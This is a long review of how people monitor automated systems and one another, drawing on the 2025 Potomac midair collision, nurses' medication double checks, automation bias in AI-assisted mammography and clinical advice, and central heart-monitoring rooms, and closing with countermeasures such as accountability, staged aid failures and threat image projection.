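Airlines give the two pilots different roles rather than simply asking both to watch everything. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring watches the path and the instruments, usually handles the radio, and speaks up when something is wrong. Pilots commonly swap these roles between flights.

Making monitoring one named pilot's duty should discourage loafing. It also makes that pilot's lapses harder to catch, because the pilot flying can look at the same instruments but may be too busy to notice what the pilot monitoring has missed.

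Lapses in monitoring are common on ordinary flights. In a 2010 NASA report, Key Dismukes and Ben Berman counted 899 deviations from procedure in observations made from the cockpit jump seat on 60 airline flights. Of these, 391 concerned monitoring, or about 6.5 per flight. The count doesn't show how many checks the crews made correctly or how many real faults they overlooked, so it isn't a miss rate. But it does mean that the kind of monitoring lapse investigators find before an accident also happens on many safe flights.

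The time that automation frees for pilots doesn't necessarily help. A study by Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler, described in the Flight Safety Foundation's *What Were They Thinking*, found that pilots may not spend all of that time thinking about the flight. This fits Skitka's student experiment, in which an aid took over some of the watching but tracking did not improve.

Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, summarises a 1996 review in which a team at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, examined accident and incident reports. Incorrect settings featured in 28% of the reports. The team strongly linked these errors to monitoring and vigilance, perhaps because nobody noticed a wrong entry until it caused a more serious problem. Only 6% of reports mentioned confusion about which mode the automation was in. The team suspected this figure was too low,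 because pilots can't easily report something they were unaware of.

Gawron also lists accidents in which a whole crew failed to notice what the instruments showed. Near Miami in 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines jet became absorbed in an apparent landing-gear fault. A light push on the control wheel disengaged the altitude hold, nobody heard the altitude warning, and the aircraft crashed. The extra people on the flight deck could not provide independent checks because they were all occupied with the same problem.

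In 2013, an Asiana Airlines pilot approaching San Francisco unintentionally switched off automatic airspeed control. The crew did not monitor the speed adequately and were slow to abandon the landing. US investigators also cited complicated automation, poor documentation and training, unclear communication and fatigue. With so many other causes, the accident can't show whether any pilot watched the speed less because colleagues were there.

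### Three people in a control tower

Air traffic controllers also share monitoring with colleagues and an automated aid. At about 20:48 on 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The NTSB's final report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes what each person in the tower was doing.

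Three people had overlapping duties to watch for conflicts between aircraft. One controller was directing both the airplanes and the helicopters, which were sometimes separate jobs. An assistant was supposed to help watch the traffic and alert this controller to conflicts. A supervisor was supposed to keep track of the overall situation, scan for conflicts and decide when to separate the two jobs. A conflict-alert system also monitored the aircraft.

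About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor on board replied that they had it in sight and asked for "visual separation", an arrangement in which pilots keep clear of another aircraft by eye. The controller agreed and turned to other traffic. Ninety seconds before the collision, the controller was handling twelve aircraft, and in the last two minutes the controller and pilots made 29 radio transmissions.

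The conflict alert then sounded. About six seconds later, and 20 seconds before the collision, the controller asked the helicopter crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. The instructor again said yes. The controller was talking to the crew of another airplane when the two aircraft collided.

The assistant was writing down the helicopters' movements when the alert sounded. The supervisor was listening to the controller's transmissions and looking out of the window, but did not remember the alert. The supervisor later said that the two jobs had not needed to be separated because there was only one helicopter at a time. In fact, five helicopters were on the radio frequency 90 seconds before the collision.

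The NTSB's main explanation for this is workload, not diffusion of responsibility, in which each of the three people would have left the watching to the others. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier. Research shows that talking to a pilot draws a controller's attention to that pilot's aircraft, and most of the aircraft this controller was talking to were in other parts of the sky. The controller also expected the helicopter to stay clear, because its crew had said they would and crews had nearly always kept such promises.

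For the supervisor, the NTSB blamed reduced alertness after more than two hours in the role without a break and more than four hours working various positions. It cites a 1989 simulation by Thackray and Touchstone in which people took longer to notice complicated conflicts, such as two aircraft on the same path at the same altitude, after more than 90 minutes of work.

The NTSB also blamed the supervisor's "complacency", but its evidence was that the supervisor failed to notice the rising traffic and the developing conflict. Dekker and Hollnagel objected to this kind of circular explanation.

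The automated aid did report the problem, so the collision was not an omission error of the kind Skitka studied. It is more likely that the controllers heard too many alerts. In the half hour before the collision, a conflict alert was audible during 18 of the controller's transmissions. The NTSB cites research estimating that 81 to 87% of conflict alerts are a nuisance. The alerts also looked and sounded the same however serious the conflict was. People who hear many needless alarms may come to respond slowly or not at all, which is the opposite of relying on an aid too much.

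Still, the controller responded to this one fairly quickly, after finishing an exchange with another helicopter. The response itself was the bigger problem, because the controller asked a question instead of issuing the safety alert that the rules called for. That alert should have given both crews the other aircraft's position and, where possible, an instruction such as to turn or climb. The NTSB concluded that such an alert could have allowed either crew to avoid the collision.

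The tower had enough staff that night to separate the helicopter and airplane jobs, and the NTSB concluded that the supervisor should have done so. A controller responsible only for the five helicopters might have given an earlier and more useful warning. With the jobs separated, each person would have had fewer aircraft to follow, whereas a fourth person watching all twelve would have had as many to follow as the other three. However, some controllers told investigators that they preferred to combine the jobs because they then didn't have to coordinate with a colleague.

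### Relying on someone else to look

The helicopter also had one pilot flying and an instructor monitoring. The instructor was evaluating the pilot, who had to work hard to hold the helicopter steady in the wind. The NTSB thinks it likely that the pilot was relying on the instructor to answer the controller and look for traffic, and that the instructor's prompt reply was reassuring.

The instructor probably gave that reply without having found the jet. The jet would have been one of several distant points of light at the time, and the instructor answered almost at once without pointing it out to the pilot. Another Army instructor told investigators of sometimes reporting traffic in sight before seeing it, if it was far away and posed no immediate threat. The instructor on the accident flight also taught aircrew coordination, which includes how to tell colleagues about traffic, and had given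 a class on it five days earlier. The controller could not tell whether the instructor had seen the jet or was saying "in sight" out of habit. The master of the Royal Majesty had likewise accepted an officer's report of a buoy that the officer had not seen.

The jet's crew received an automated traffic alert 19 seconds before the collision. The captain was turning to line up with the runway. The first officer, who was monitoring, had to watch both the approach and another airplane that was about to take off across their path. Skitka's busy co-pilots were realistic in this respect. The crew could also hear the controller asking the helicopter about a "CRJ", their type of aircraft, and telling it to pass behind. The NTSB notes that these calls could have reassured the crew, but they did not discuss them, so nobody knows whether they took them in.

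The controller, the helicopter's pilot and the jet's crew therefore all had reason to think that someone else was dealing with the danger. But much of this reliance was built into the system. Visual separation formally makes pilots responsible for keeping clear of other aircraft, and a pilot who concentrates on flying while a colleague looks out is following a normal division of labour rather than loafing.

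More effort might not have been enough. Two aircraft on a collision course barely move in each other's windows, and that night each had city lights behind it. The NTSB cites a mathematical model of aircraft closing at 120 knots in daylight, in which the chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft does not reach 85% until 12 seconds before impact.

In its investigation, released in October 2026, the Army faulted the controller for giving the helicopter crew imprecise information and not warning the jet, but also acknowledged the military's failings. *Army finds systemic failures behind DC midair collision and calls for safety fixes* (Funk, 2026) also reports that the FAA has since prohibited controllers from relying on pilots to maintain visual separation in busy airspace.

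### Did the equipment fail?

*Human Factors for Space Operators*, a 2025 paper for satellite operators by Stilwell, Quakenbush and colleagues from MITRE and other organisations, explains the accident differently. It says that the helicopter pilot relied on information from automated systems, and that the collision would not have happened if the equipment had worked properly. The paper came out before the NTSB had finished its investigation, and the NTSB's final report supports little of this account.

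The helicopter crew were supposed to keep clear of the jet by eye and had no built-in system to warn them of other aircraft. A tablet application could have alerted them 48 seconds before the collision, but Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets on this low-level route, and their helmets could not receive the application's audio.

The altimeter comes closest to what Stilwell and colleagues describe. It probably showed the helicopter about 100 feet lower than it was, so the crew believed they were below the route's 200-foot limit when they were well above it. The aircraft collided at 278 feet. Investigators found no sign of a malfunction; several small errors, each within the permitted tolerance, had added up. A more accurate reading might have kept the helicopter low enough to avoid the impact, but not by a safe distance. Even at 200 feet along the eastern shoreline, a helicopter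 would have been only about 75 feet from a jet on the normal approach.

The jet's collision-avoidance system worked as designed. It gave a traffic alert, but it gives no manoeuvring instructions at such a low altitude. Incorrect settings stopped the helicopter's transponder from broadcasting its position by a system called ADS-B. But the jet could not receive those broadcasts, and the NTSB concluded that they would not have improved the controller's information either.

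Radio problems mattered more. Poor reception removed the word "circling" from the controller's first message, so the helicopter crew missed a hint that the jet would approach from an unusual direction. Later, someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked the instruction to pass behind the jet. Hearing either message in full might have changed what the crew did, but the NTSB does not say it would have prevented the collision.

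Stilwell and colleagues ask whether people have a means of detecting that an automated system has failed, and whether they are in a fit state to do so. Those are good questions for any control centre, but this accident illustrates them poorly. A crew that confirmed the altimeter was working normally could still have been 100 feet too high if they did not know how large an altimeter's error can be in normal operation.

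### Why accident reports seldom establish social loafing

An investigator cannot show that someone loafed without knowing how carefully that person would have watched alone. The tower assistant, for example, may have been taking notes because the controller was already watching the traffic. But note-taking was also a routine part of the job, so an assistant who never loafed might have been doing the same thing at that moment. The NTSB concluded that watching the aircraft should have taken priority, but that conclusion does not explain why the assistant was taking notes instead.

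Investigators also have little direct evidence of where people were looking. Recorders capture voices, radio calls and aircraft movements, but the NTSB had to infer what the controller was paying attention to mostly from who was speaking to whom. Interviews can help, but people can be sincerely wrong about what they checked, as were the pilots who remembered signs of fire that did not exist.

Accident reports are a biased sample as well. When a second pilot notices a wrong setting and corrects it, there is usually no accident to investigate. The reports will therefore contain many cases in which a colleague failed to help and few in which one did, even if colleagues catch most errors.

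Investigators mainly look for causes that an organisation can correct. The NTSB's findings on the Washington collision concentrate on the helicopter route, the reliance on visual separation and the workload in the tower. According to Funk, the Army's report also assigned responsibility broadly, and Tim Lilley, whose son was the jet's first officer, criticised it for leaving important questions unanswered. Redesigning a dangerous route is more useful than establishing whether a supervisor would have scanned the sky more often without two colleagues in the room. Researchers could test whether colleagues affect scanning by giving the same controllers matched simulated conflicts, both alone and with a colleague, while recording their eye movements and keeping each person's workload the same.

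## What hospital evidence shows

Hospitals repeat the same checks thousands of times, so researchers can compare doses and scans that had a second check with those that did not. Accidents are harder to compare because they are rare and seldom alike. Most of the hospital research covers nurses who check medicines in pairs and radiologists who read scans with the help of software. There is less evidence about staff who watch many patients' heart monitors from a central room, although their work is more like that of control centre operators.

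### Two nurses, one dose

Many hospitals, especially in their children's wards, require a second nurse to check certain medicines before the patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out from the chart what the patient should get, without hearing the first nurse's answer. If the first nurse holds up the syringe and says "four milligrams of morphine, all right?", the check is primed, because the second nurse expects to see that dose.

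Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara (2012), in *Double checking the administration of medicines*, found 16 studies of double checking, only one of which was a randomised trial on hospital wards. That trial ran for 46 weeks in an Australian geriatric unit. One ward switched from two nurses to one halfway through, another switched from one to two, and a third used two throughout. Nurses made 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when working alone and 2.12 when working in pairs, a drop of 29%. Using one nurse saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so the second nurse spent about 20 hours for each error prevented.

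Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, point out that this trial relied on voluntary incident reports for some types of error, so it probably missed many of them. They rated only three of the 13 studies they found as good, and one of those three did not measure whether double-checking reduced errors. In another, observers watched Finnish nurses give 1,058 doses, and the odds of an error were 56% lower when the nurses double-checked. But the study did not assign double checks at random, so the double-checked doses may have differed from the rest in other ways.

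The third good study was an experiment in which 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses treated a simulated patient, with two errors planted by the experimenters. Among the pairs required to double-check, 33% caught a wrong dose and 100% caught a wrong drug, compared with 9% and 54% in the other group. Two nurses checking independently, each as well as the single checkers, would have caught about 17% of the wrong doses and 79% of the wrong drugs. The double-checking pairs did better than this, but each group had only about 20 pairs. The double-checkers were also giving insulin while the others were giving a sedative, and nurses may take more care with insulin even when they don't have to double-check.

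Westbrook and colleagues ran a much larger study in a children's hospital in Sydney (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, 2020). Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the patients' charts. The table gives the number of errors per 100 doses, with incomplete double checks counted as single checks.

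| Hospital policy | Single check | Double check |
|---|---|---|
| Double check required (3,563 doses) | 71 | 72 |
| Double check optional (1,577 doses) | 37 | 29 |

These rates are hundreds of times higher than those in the Australian trial. The patients, drugs and definitions differed, but much of the gap must exist because researchers watched nurses instead of waiting for reports. Some doses had several errors, and about 41% of those that required a double check had at least one error. An error here meant any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, and most errors could have done little harm.

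Where policy required a double check, doing one made no detectable difference to the odds of an error. After adjusting for the patient, the nurse and the circumstances, Westbrook and colleagues estimated that the odds were 11% lower with a double check, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 21% higher. The estimate is imprecise because nurses skipped or cut short the double check on only 231 of these doses. They may also have skipped it mainly on doses they found easy.

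When double checks were optional, doses that received one had significantly fewer errors. Nurses with under two years' experience were the most likely to ask for a check, which suggests that some asked because they were unsure. A second opinion on a doubtful dose is probably more useful than a routine one. But nurses who ask for a check may also be more careful in general, and the researchers could not adjust for that.

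Each double check took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes. Across the hospital, that came to about 133 hours of nursing time a day and cost roughly 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

### Loafing, or something simpler?

Of the 3,563 doses that required an independent double check, only 36 received one. Nurses did a primed check on 3,296 of them, although the policy explained in detail why and how to work separately. The Sydney study therefore tested checks that two nurses did together. It can't show whether independent checks work, because there were too few to analyse.

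It also cannot show social loafing, because nobody compared how carefully the same nurse prepares a dose with and without a colleague to check it afterwards. However, Alsulami and colleagues report that nurses in several interview and questionnaire studies saw drawbacks in double-checking, and that some feared it made them feel less responsible and could even lead to errors. In the simulated-patient experiment, observers also saw junior nurses fail to correct a senior colleague. This is deference to authority, which can defeat a check even when the second person has looked carefully and found the error.

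The second check often fails to be independent for more mundane reasons. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague hindered checking. Nurses also skipped the check when they thought the risk was low or felt confident in their own and their colleagues' accuracy. Relying on a colleague's accuracy is close to free riding, but it may be a sensible choice for a nurse with a reliable colleague and several patients waiting.

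*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, concluded that primed checks had become a way to collect the two required signatures. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts. A control-centre operator who skips a round of pump checks because the last fifty found nothing is reasoning the same way.

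In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors had already occurred when the nurses began their double check, and the nurses caught none of them. In 14 cases they checked the step that contained the error but did not notice it. In the other 15, the check did not cover that step. So about half of the failures came from not checking the step and half from not noticing the error, much as in the space-capsule experiments. The nurses were working fast in a simulated emergency and might do better on a quiet ward. However, participants in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation of giving opioids, also completed a median of only one of the seven items in a double check.

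Experts disagree about what hospitals should do. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them* replied to Koyama and colleagues by defending the judicious use of independent checks. Westbrook and colleagues answer that there isn't enough evidence that even these are worth the time. The data are compatible with both positions because hardly anyone has observed large numbers of independent checks. A control centre that requires two signatures on a command may have the same problem, and should find out how its staff perform the second check before asking how much it helps.

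### When the software misses a cancer

Research on medical images isolates the effect of an automated aid because the radiologist and the software usually interact only through marks or scores on a screen. A human colleague can also influence a nurse by talking, hesitating or asserting seniority.

In 2004 Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues reported an experiment on early computer-aided detection, in which software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram. They deliberately included many cancers that the software had failed to mark properly. Readers working without the software detected 46% of the cancers it had left unmarked, while a separate group who could see its output detected 21%. These are omission errors, since readers seem to have taken the absence of marks to mean that there was nothing to find.

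The software has improved greatly since then, but a recent experiment with modern AI found a similar effect. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), ten readers from England's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The same people read the same cases both ways, so a difference in skill between groups can't explain the drop. But the sample was small, and the researchers had again chosen a set of cases on which the AI failed unusually often.

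Dratsch and colleagues (2023) studied commission errors instead. They told 27 radiologists that a new AI system had suggested a category for each of 50 mammograms, on the standard scale from normal to highly suspicious. The researchers had actually written the suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table, based on Sánchez's summary, shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

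| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but very experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The drop overstates the harm of bad advice because it is measured against performance with good advice. Radiologists with no advice would presumably have scored somewhere in between. The participants also knew that no patient's treatment depended on their answers.

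Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice damaged physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether it came from an AI or a human expert. This suggests that a control room operator who hears a confident but mistaken explanation from a colleague may be no safer than one who reads it on a screen.

### Why a screening trial can still succeed

AI support improved breast screening in the largest randomised trial so far, MASAI in Sweden, although these experiments might suggest it would make screening worse. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. The AI scored the mammograms for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women,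 compared with 5.0 in the other group, and had 44% fewer readings to do.

Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers does not necessarily mean missing fewer dangerous ones. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. Some of these grow after the mammogram, but they are the closest measure a screening programme has of missed cancers. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Given the uncertainty, AI support could plausibly result in anywhere from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, which is just within the 20% increase that the researchers had set in advance as the most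 they would accept. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of all cancers, counting interval cancers as misses, while standard reading detected 73.8%. Healthy women were equally likely to get a correct all-clear in both groups.

The results of MASAI and the reader experiments are compatible. The experiments focused on cases the AI got wrong, while MASAI counted all cases, most of which the AI got right. The invented figures below illustrate this, assuming that the AI flags 80 of 100 cancers and that readers who rely on it become half as likely to spot the other 20.

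| Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 80 that the AI flags | 64 | 76 |
| 20 that the AI does not flag | 10 | 5 |
| All 100 | 74 | 81 |

Automation bias in this example is severe, even though the totals are close to those in MASAI. With AI, readers miss seven fewer cancers overall, but they miss 75% of the cancers it doesn't flag, up from 50%. At these rates, AI would make screening worse overall only if it failed to flag more than three in eight cancers. Skitka's flight simulation produced the same pattern.

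MASAI does not show whether there was any bias or how strong it was. Researchers could find out by running the AI on the standard group's mammograms, since the radiologists who read those never saw its output. They could then compare how many of the cancers with low AI scores the radiologists found in each group. The comparison would have to allow for the fact that only one radiologist read most of the low-scoring mammograms in the AI group.

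Sorting the mammograms may also have affected how people read them. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* notes that a reading list with more cancers may shift a radiologist's threshold for reporting cancer. This fits the vigilance research, and part of MASAI's success could be due to the sorting rather than the AI's marks.

### AI in place of one of the two readers

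A hospital can also use AI as one of two readers, a form of parallel redundancy. The AI and a radiologist each give an opinion, and if either finds something suspicious, radiologists discuss the case.

The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested this arrangement without removing any radiologist. Two radiologists and an AI each assessed every woman's mammograms, and the researchers compared combinations of the three. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus the AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a plausible range from no difference to 9% more. The AI alone found 2% fewer, which was also within the limit the researchers had set.

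*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD could not see the AI's results, so an AI mistake could not mislead them as it did Dratsch's volunteers. The study gives a good estimate of what a machine and an unbiased person can achieve together.

ScreenTrustCAD is weaker evidence of how a radiologist would work after a year with an AI as the only other reader, because each radiologist in the study knew that a human colleague was reading the same images. If radiologists checked less carefully once they believed that an excellent AI was also reading the images, the combination of radiologist and AI would lose some of its advantage, even if nobody could see the AI's answers. On the other hand, a radiologist who knew that no other person would look might take more care. A trial in which hospitals removed the second human reader would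 capture both effects.

The effect of AI support also depends on how the work is staffed. In South Korea, where a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, the AI-STREAM study found that AI support raised detection from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, with no significant change in the number of women called back. This result supports giving a single radiologist an AI aid, but it isn't evidence for replacing a radiologist with AI.

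On 23 November 2026, England launched a trial of AI-aided breast cancer screening that should involve nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). It could include enough cancers missed by the AI to study them separately, whereas the smaller trials may have too few.

### Wrong advice in other clinical work

Breast screening is unusually well suited to AI because radiologists can check a marked area by looking at it. Doctors given advice on a diagnosis or prescription may have much more to check.

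*Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2012) reviewed 74 studies, many of them clinical. It estimated that wrong advice from a decision aid raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. In studies that recorded answers before and after the advice, people changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6 to 11% of cases. These effects are much smaller than those in Dratsch's experiment, so a single striking result is a poor guide to the size of automation bias elsewhere.

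*Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) examined 40 studies and found automation bias in single tasks as well as in multitasking, to which it was commonly thought to be limited. The single-task cases typically involved making a diagnosis with an aid whose answer was hard to verify. In the 1993 flight experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people with no other task caught nearly all of the automation's failures, but they only had to look at gauges. Relieving an operator of other duties may therefore be enough to restore checking of a simple alarm, but not of an aid that diagnoses a complicated fault.

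*Black Box Warning* cites a study of real patients' electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The laboratory results would suggest a much higher rate of acceptance.

Clinicians can catch a decision aid's mistakes only if they have reason to doubt it, and they may have little idea how often it is wrong. Sánchez describes a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hundreds of American hospitals were using before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily notice these error rates, and an operator can't judge an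 alarm system's miss rate from the alarms it raises.

In a trial that Qazi and colleagues first reported in 2025, 44 physicians worked through six written cases and could choose whether to consult a large language model. All had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. The model's suggestions were correct for half of the physicians and contained serious errors in three of the cases for the rest. The group with the flawed advice scored about 73% on diagnostic accuracy, compared with about 85% for the other group. Training did not make the physicians immune to bad advice, but because all of them had received the training, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

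Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it. The model alone scored 92%, so they would have done far better by copying its answers. The trial did not establish why they didn't. They may have asked it poor questions, or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Models are much stronger now, but users still have to tell good advice from bad. A centre that measures only how often operators overrule an aid can't tell whether they were right to do so.

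Relying on an aid may also affect how people perform without it. In four Polish clinics, 19 experienced doctors performed colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) before and after the clinics introduced AI that highlights possible growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have got used to being prompted, but the patients may also have changed, for example if the doctors tended to use the AI on those at higher risk. The result is a reason to measure how operators manage during an outage of their aid, though one study of this kind is not enough to expect a decline.

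### One room, many heart monitors

Patients with possible heart trouble often wear electrodes that send their heart rhythm to a monitor. In some hospitals, technicians in a central room watch these signals for patients on many wards and telephone a nurse when something looks wrong. Software raises the alarms, most patients are fine at any given moment, and the technicians can't see them. This is supervisory control, similar to the work of satellite or pipeline operators.

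The Cleveland Clinic, an American hospital group, monitors patients from a central unit away from the wards. *Feasibility and Usability of Patch-based Continuous Cardiac Rhythm Monitoring* reports that this unit gave accurate early notice in 79% of calls to the hospital's emergency team. The original study, which Cantillon and colleagues published in 2016, shows that the figure covers only calls in which the patient's heart rate or rhythm had changed within the previous hour. There were 979 such calls, and the unit gave accurate notice of 772 of them.

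That leaves 207 cases, or 21%, without an accurate warning. Some of these signals may never have reached the technicians, so the figure should not be read as their own miss rate. About 42% of the unit's notifications concerned technical problems such as loose electrodes or lost signals. A patient whose electrode has fallen off can deteriorate without any alarm. A second technician looking at the same blank trace would not see the deterioration either, and could help only by noticing sooner that the signal had gone.

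Technicians could also call the emergency team directly. They did so before 27 cardiac arrests, and doctors restored the patient's circulation in 25 of these (93%). This is encouraging, but there was no comparable group without the early call, and the technicians may have recognised the most treatable cases most easily. The total number of cardiac arrests hardly changed, from 126 in the 13 months before the hospital standardised its monitoring to 122 in the 13 months after. Over the same period the hospital monitored about 15% fewer patients at a time, so it evidently reduced monitoring without obvious harm.

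Reducing the number of monitored patients matters because an alarm rate that is tolerable at one bedside becomes intolerable when one technician watches many patients. *Indication‐specific event rates among hospitalized patients undergoing continuous cardiac monitoring* cites a study of low-risk patients with chest pain whose monitoring almost never changed their treatment but produced an average of 4.7 alarms an hour. If each of 40 patients in a central room set off that many, the technician would face 188 alarms an hour, or about one every 19 seconds. Central rooms can adjust their alarm settings to avoid this.

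In *Patient Load Effects on Response Time to Critical Arrhythmias in Cardiac Telemetry*, Segall and colleagues (2015) assigned each of 42 monitoring technicians and cardiac nurses to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients in a four-hour simulation. Most of the signals were recordings from real patients. Participants also had to keep records and make telephone calls, as they would at work. During the simulation, one patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that kills within minutes without treatment, and the researchers timed how long the participant took to report it.

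Participants with more patients took significantly longer to respond to the emergency. Those with 48 patients were also more likely than any other group to exceed the researchers' target of 20 seconds. Their handling of less urgent events got worse too. With about eight people in each group and a single emergency per person, the experiment can't identify a safe maximum or show that 40 patients is acceptable. The participants had relevant experience, and because each monitored alone, social loafing can't explain the delays.

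Social loafing could arise between the central room and the ward. A nurse who knows that a technician is watching the heart monitors may look at them less often, while the technician may assume that a nurse at the bedside will notice if a patient looks ill. Some of this is intended, because nurses have other work to do. The danger is in cases that each expects the other to catch, such as a patient whose signal has dropped out. A hospital could measure this by comparing how often nurses look at the bedside monitor on similar wards with and without central monitoring.

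A hospital that can afford a second technician for 48 patients can split the patients between the two or have both watch them all. Results from Segall and colleagues suggest that technicians would respond faster with 24 patients each, but each patient would then have only one technician watching. The study did not test pairs, so it doesn't show which arrangement would miss fewer emergencies. A control centre that adds a second operator faces the same choice whenever there is more to watch than one person can comfortably follow.

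## Which countermeasures restore checking

A fault that an automated aid misses goes unhandled unless an operator has a reason to look, looks at data that could reveal it, recognises it, and gets someone to act. Most remedies help with only one or two of these steps. For instance, teaching staff to speak up does little if nobody has looked at the data.

### Holding operators responsible for the right thing

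In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether people check an aid more carefully when they expect to answer for their work. The 181 participants used an aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Those held accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for speed or for tracking a target did not reduce either type of error.

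What operators must answer for therefore matters. Rating them on how quickly they acknowledge alarms gives them no extra reason to look for faults that trigger no alarm, and may discourage them from looking.

The promise of feedback helped the Berlin volunteers, but accountability made no clear difference to the pilots whom Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested. Accountability may help most where nobody normally reviews how well each person monitors, as in many control rooms.

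To give individual feedback, a centre needs a record of who checked what. Computer logs provide one easily, but they include only which readings an operator opened, not what the operator took in. Operators who know that managers count clicks could open temperature histories without reading them.

Logging may also damage trust among staff, though there is little direct evidence from control rooms. Shively, Lachter and colleagues recall in *Crew Resource Management for Automated Teammates (CRM-A)* that airlines once expected near-perfect performance, and that crew members tended to play down their errors because admitting them carried a professional and social penalty. If managers use logs to punish people, operators have a similar reason to hide a missed check or keep quiet about a colleague's.

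One solution is to show each operator's figures only to that operator and give managers the figures for the whole team. Harkins and Szymanski's counting task suggests that private feedback may be enough, though it would probably work less well on operators who don't care about the result.

### Letting trainees see the aid fail

Trainees who have only seen an aid work correctly have little reason to check it. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 people run a simulated plant with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm. The others were only told that the aid might fail.

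Participants who had experienced missed alarms checked for them more and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than other participants did, and made just as many commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 75% of the participants in this study followed a wrong diagnosis.

After a failure, people seem to have learned that a problem could occur without an alarm, but not that a diagnosis could be wrong. Skitka's warning to students, by contrast, reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Trainers should therefore stage both kinds of failure, for example by having a simulated pump overheat without an alarm and later having the aid identify the wrong valve as faulty.

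With only 24 people, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on commission errors. It was also a laboratory study, so it can't show whether the lesson lasts through a year in which the real aid works perfectly. Repeating the exercise uses simulator time and takes operators off the roster.

Staging too many failures in the simulator could make operators distrust an aid that, like Skitka's, is imperfect but still better than none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests helping users form accurate expectations of how a system performs. Trainers can do this by telling trainees how often the real aid fails, and that this is less often than in the simulator.

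### Planting faults in live work

Airports test baggage screeners while they work. A system called threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the inserted item; otherwise, staff search the bag.

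The idea of planting items for people to find is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1964 discussion of people monitoring radar or inspecting factory goods. Planted items make targets less rare and give people feedback that real work hardly ever provides.

The best evidence on how well planted images measure screeners' performance comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analysed 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Planted items appeared in 2.9% of bag images. In the airport's covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint, and screeners caught 79% of them.

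Screeners who found a larger share of planted images were also more likely to pass covert tests, with a one standard deviation increase in that share associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing. But screeners found a larger share of planted images than of real items, so finding 90% of planted images doesn't mean a screener will catch 90% of real threats.

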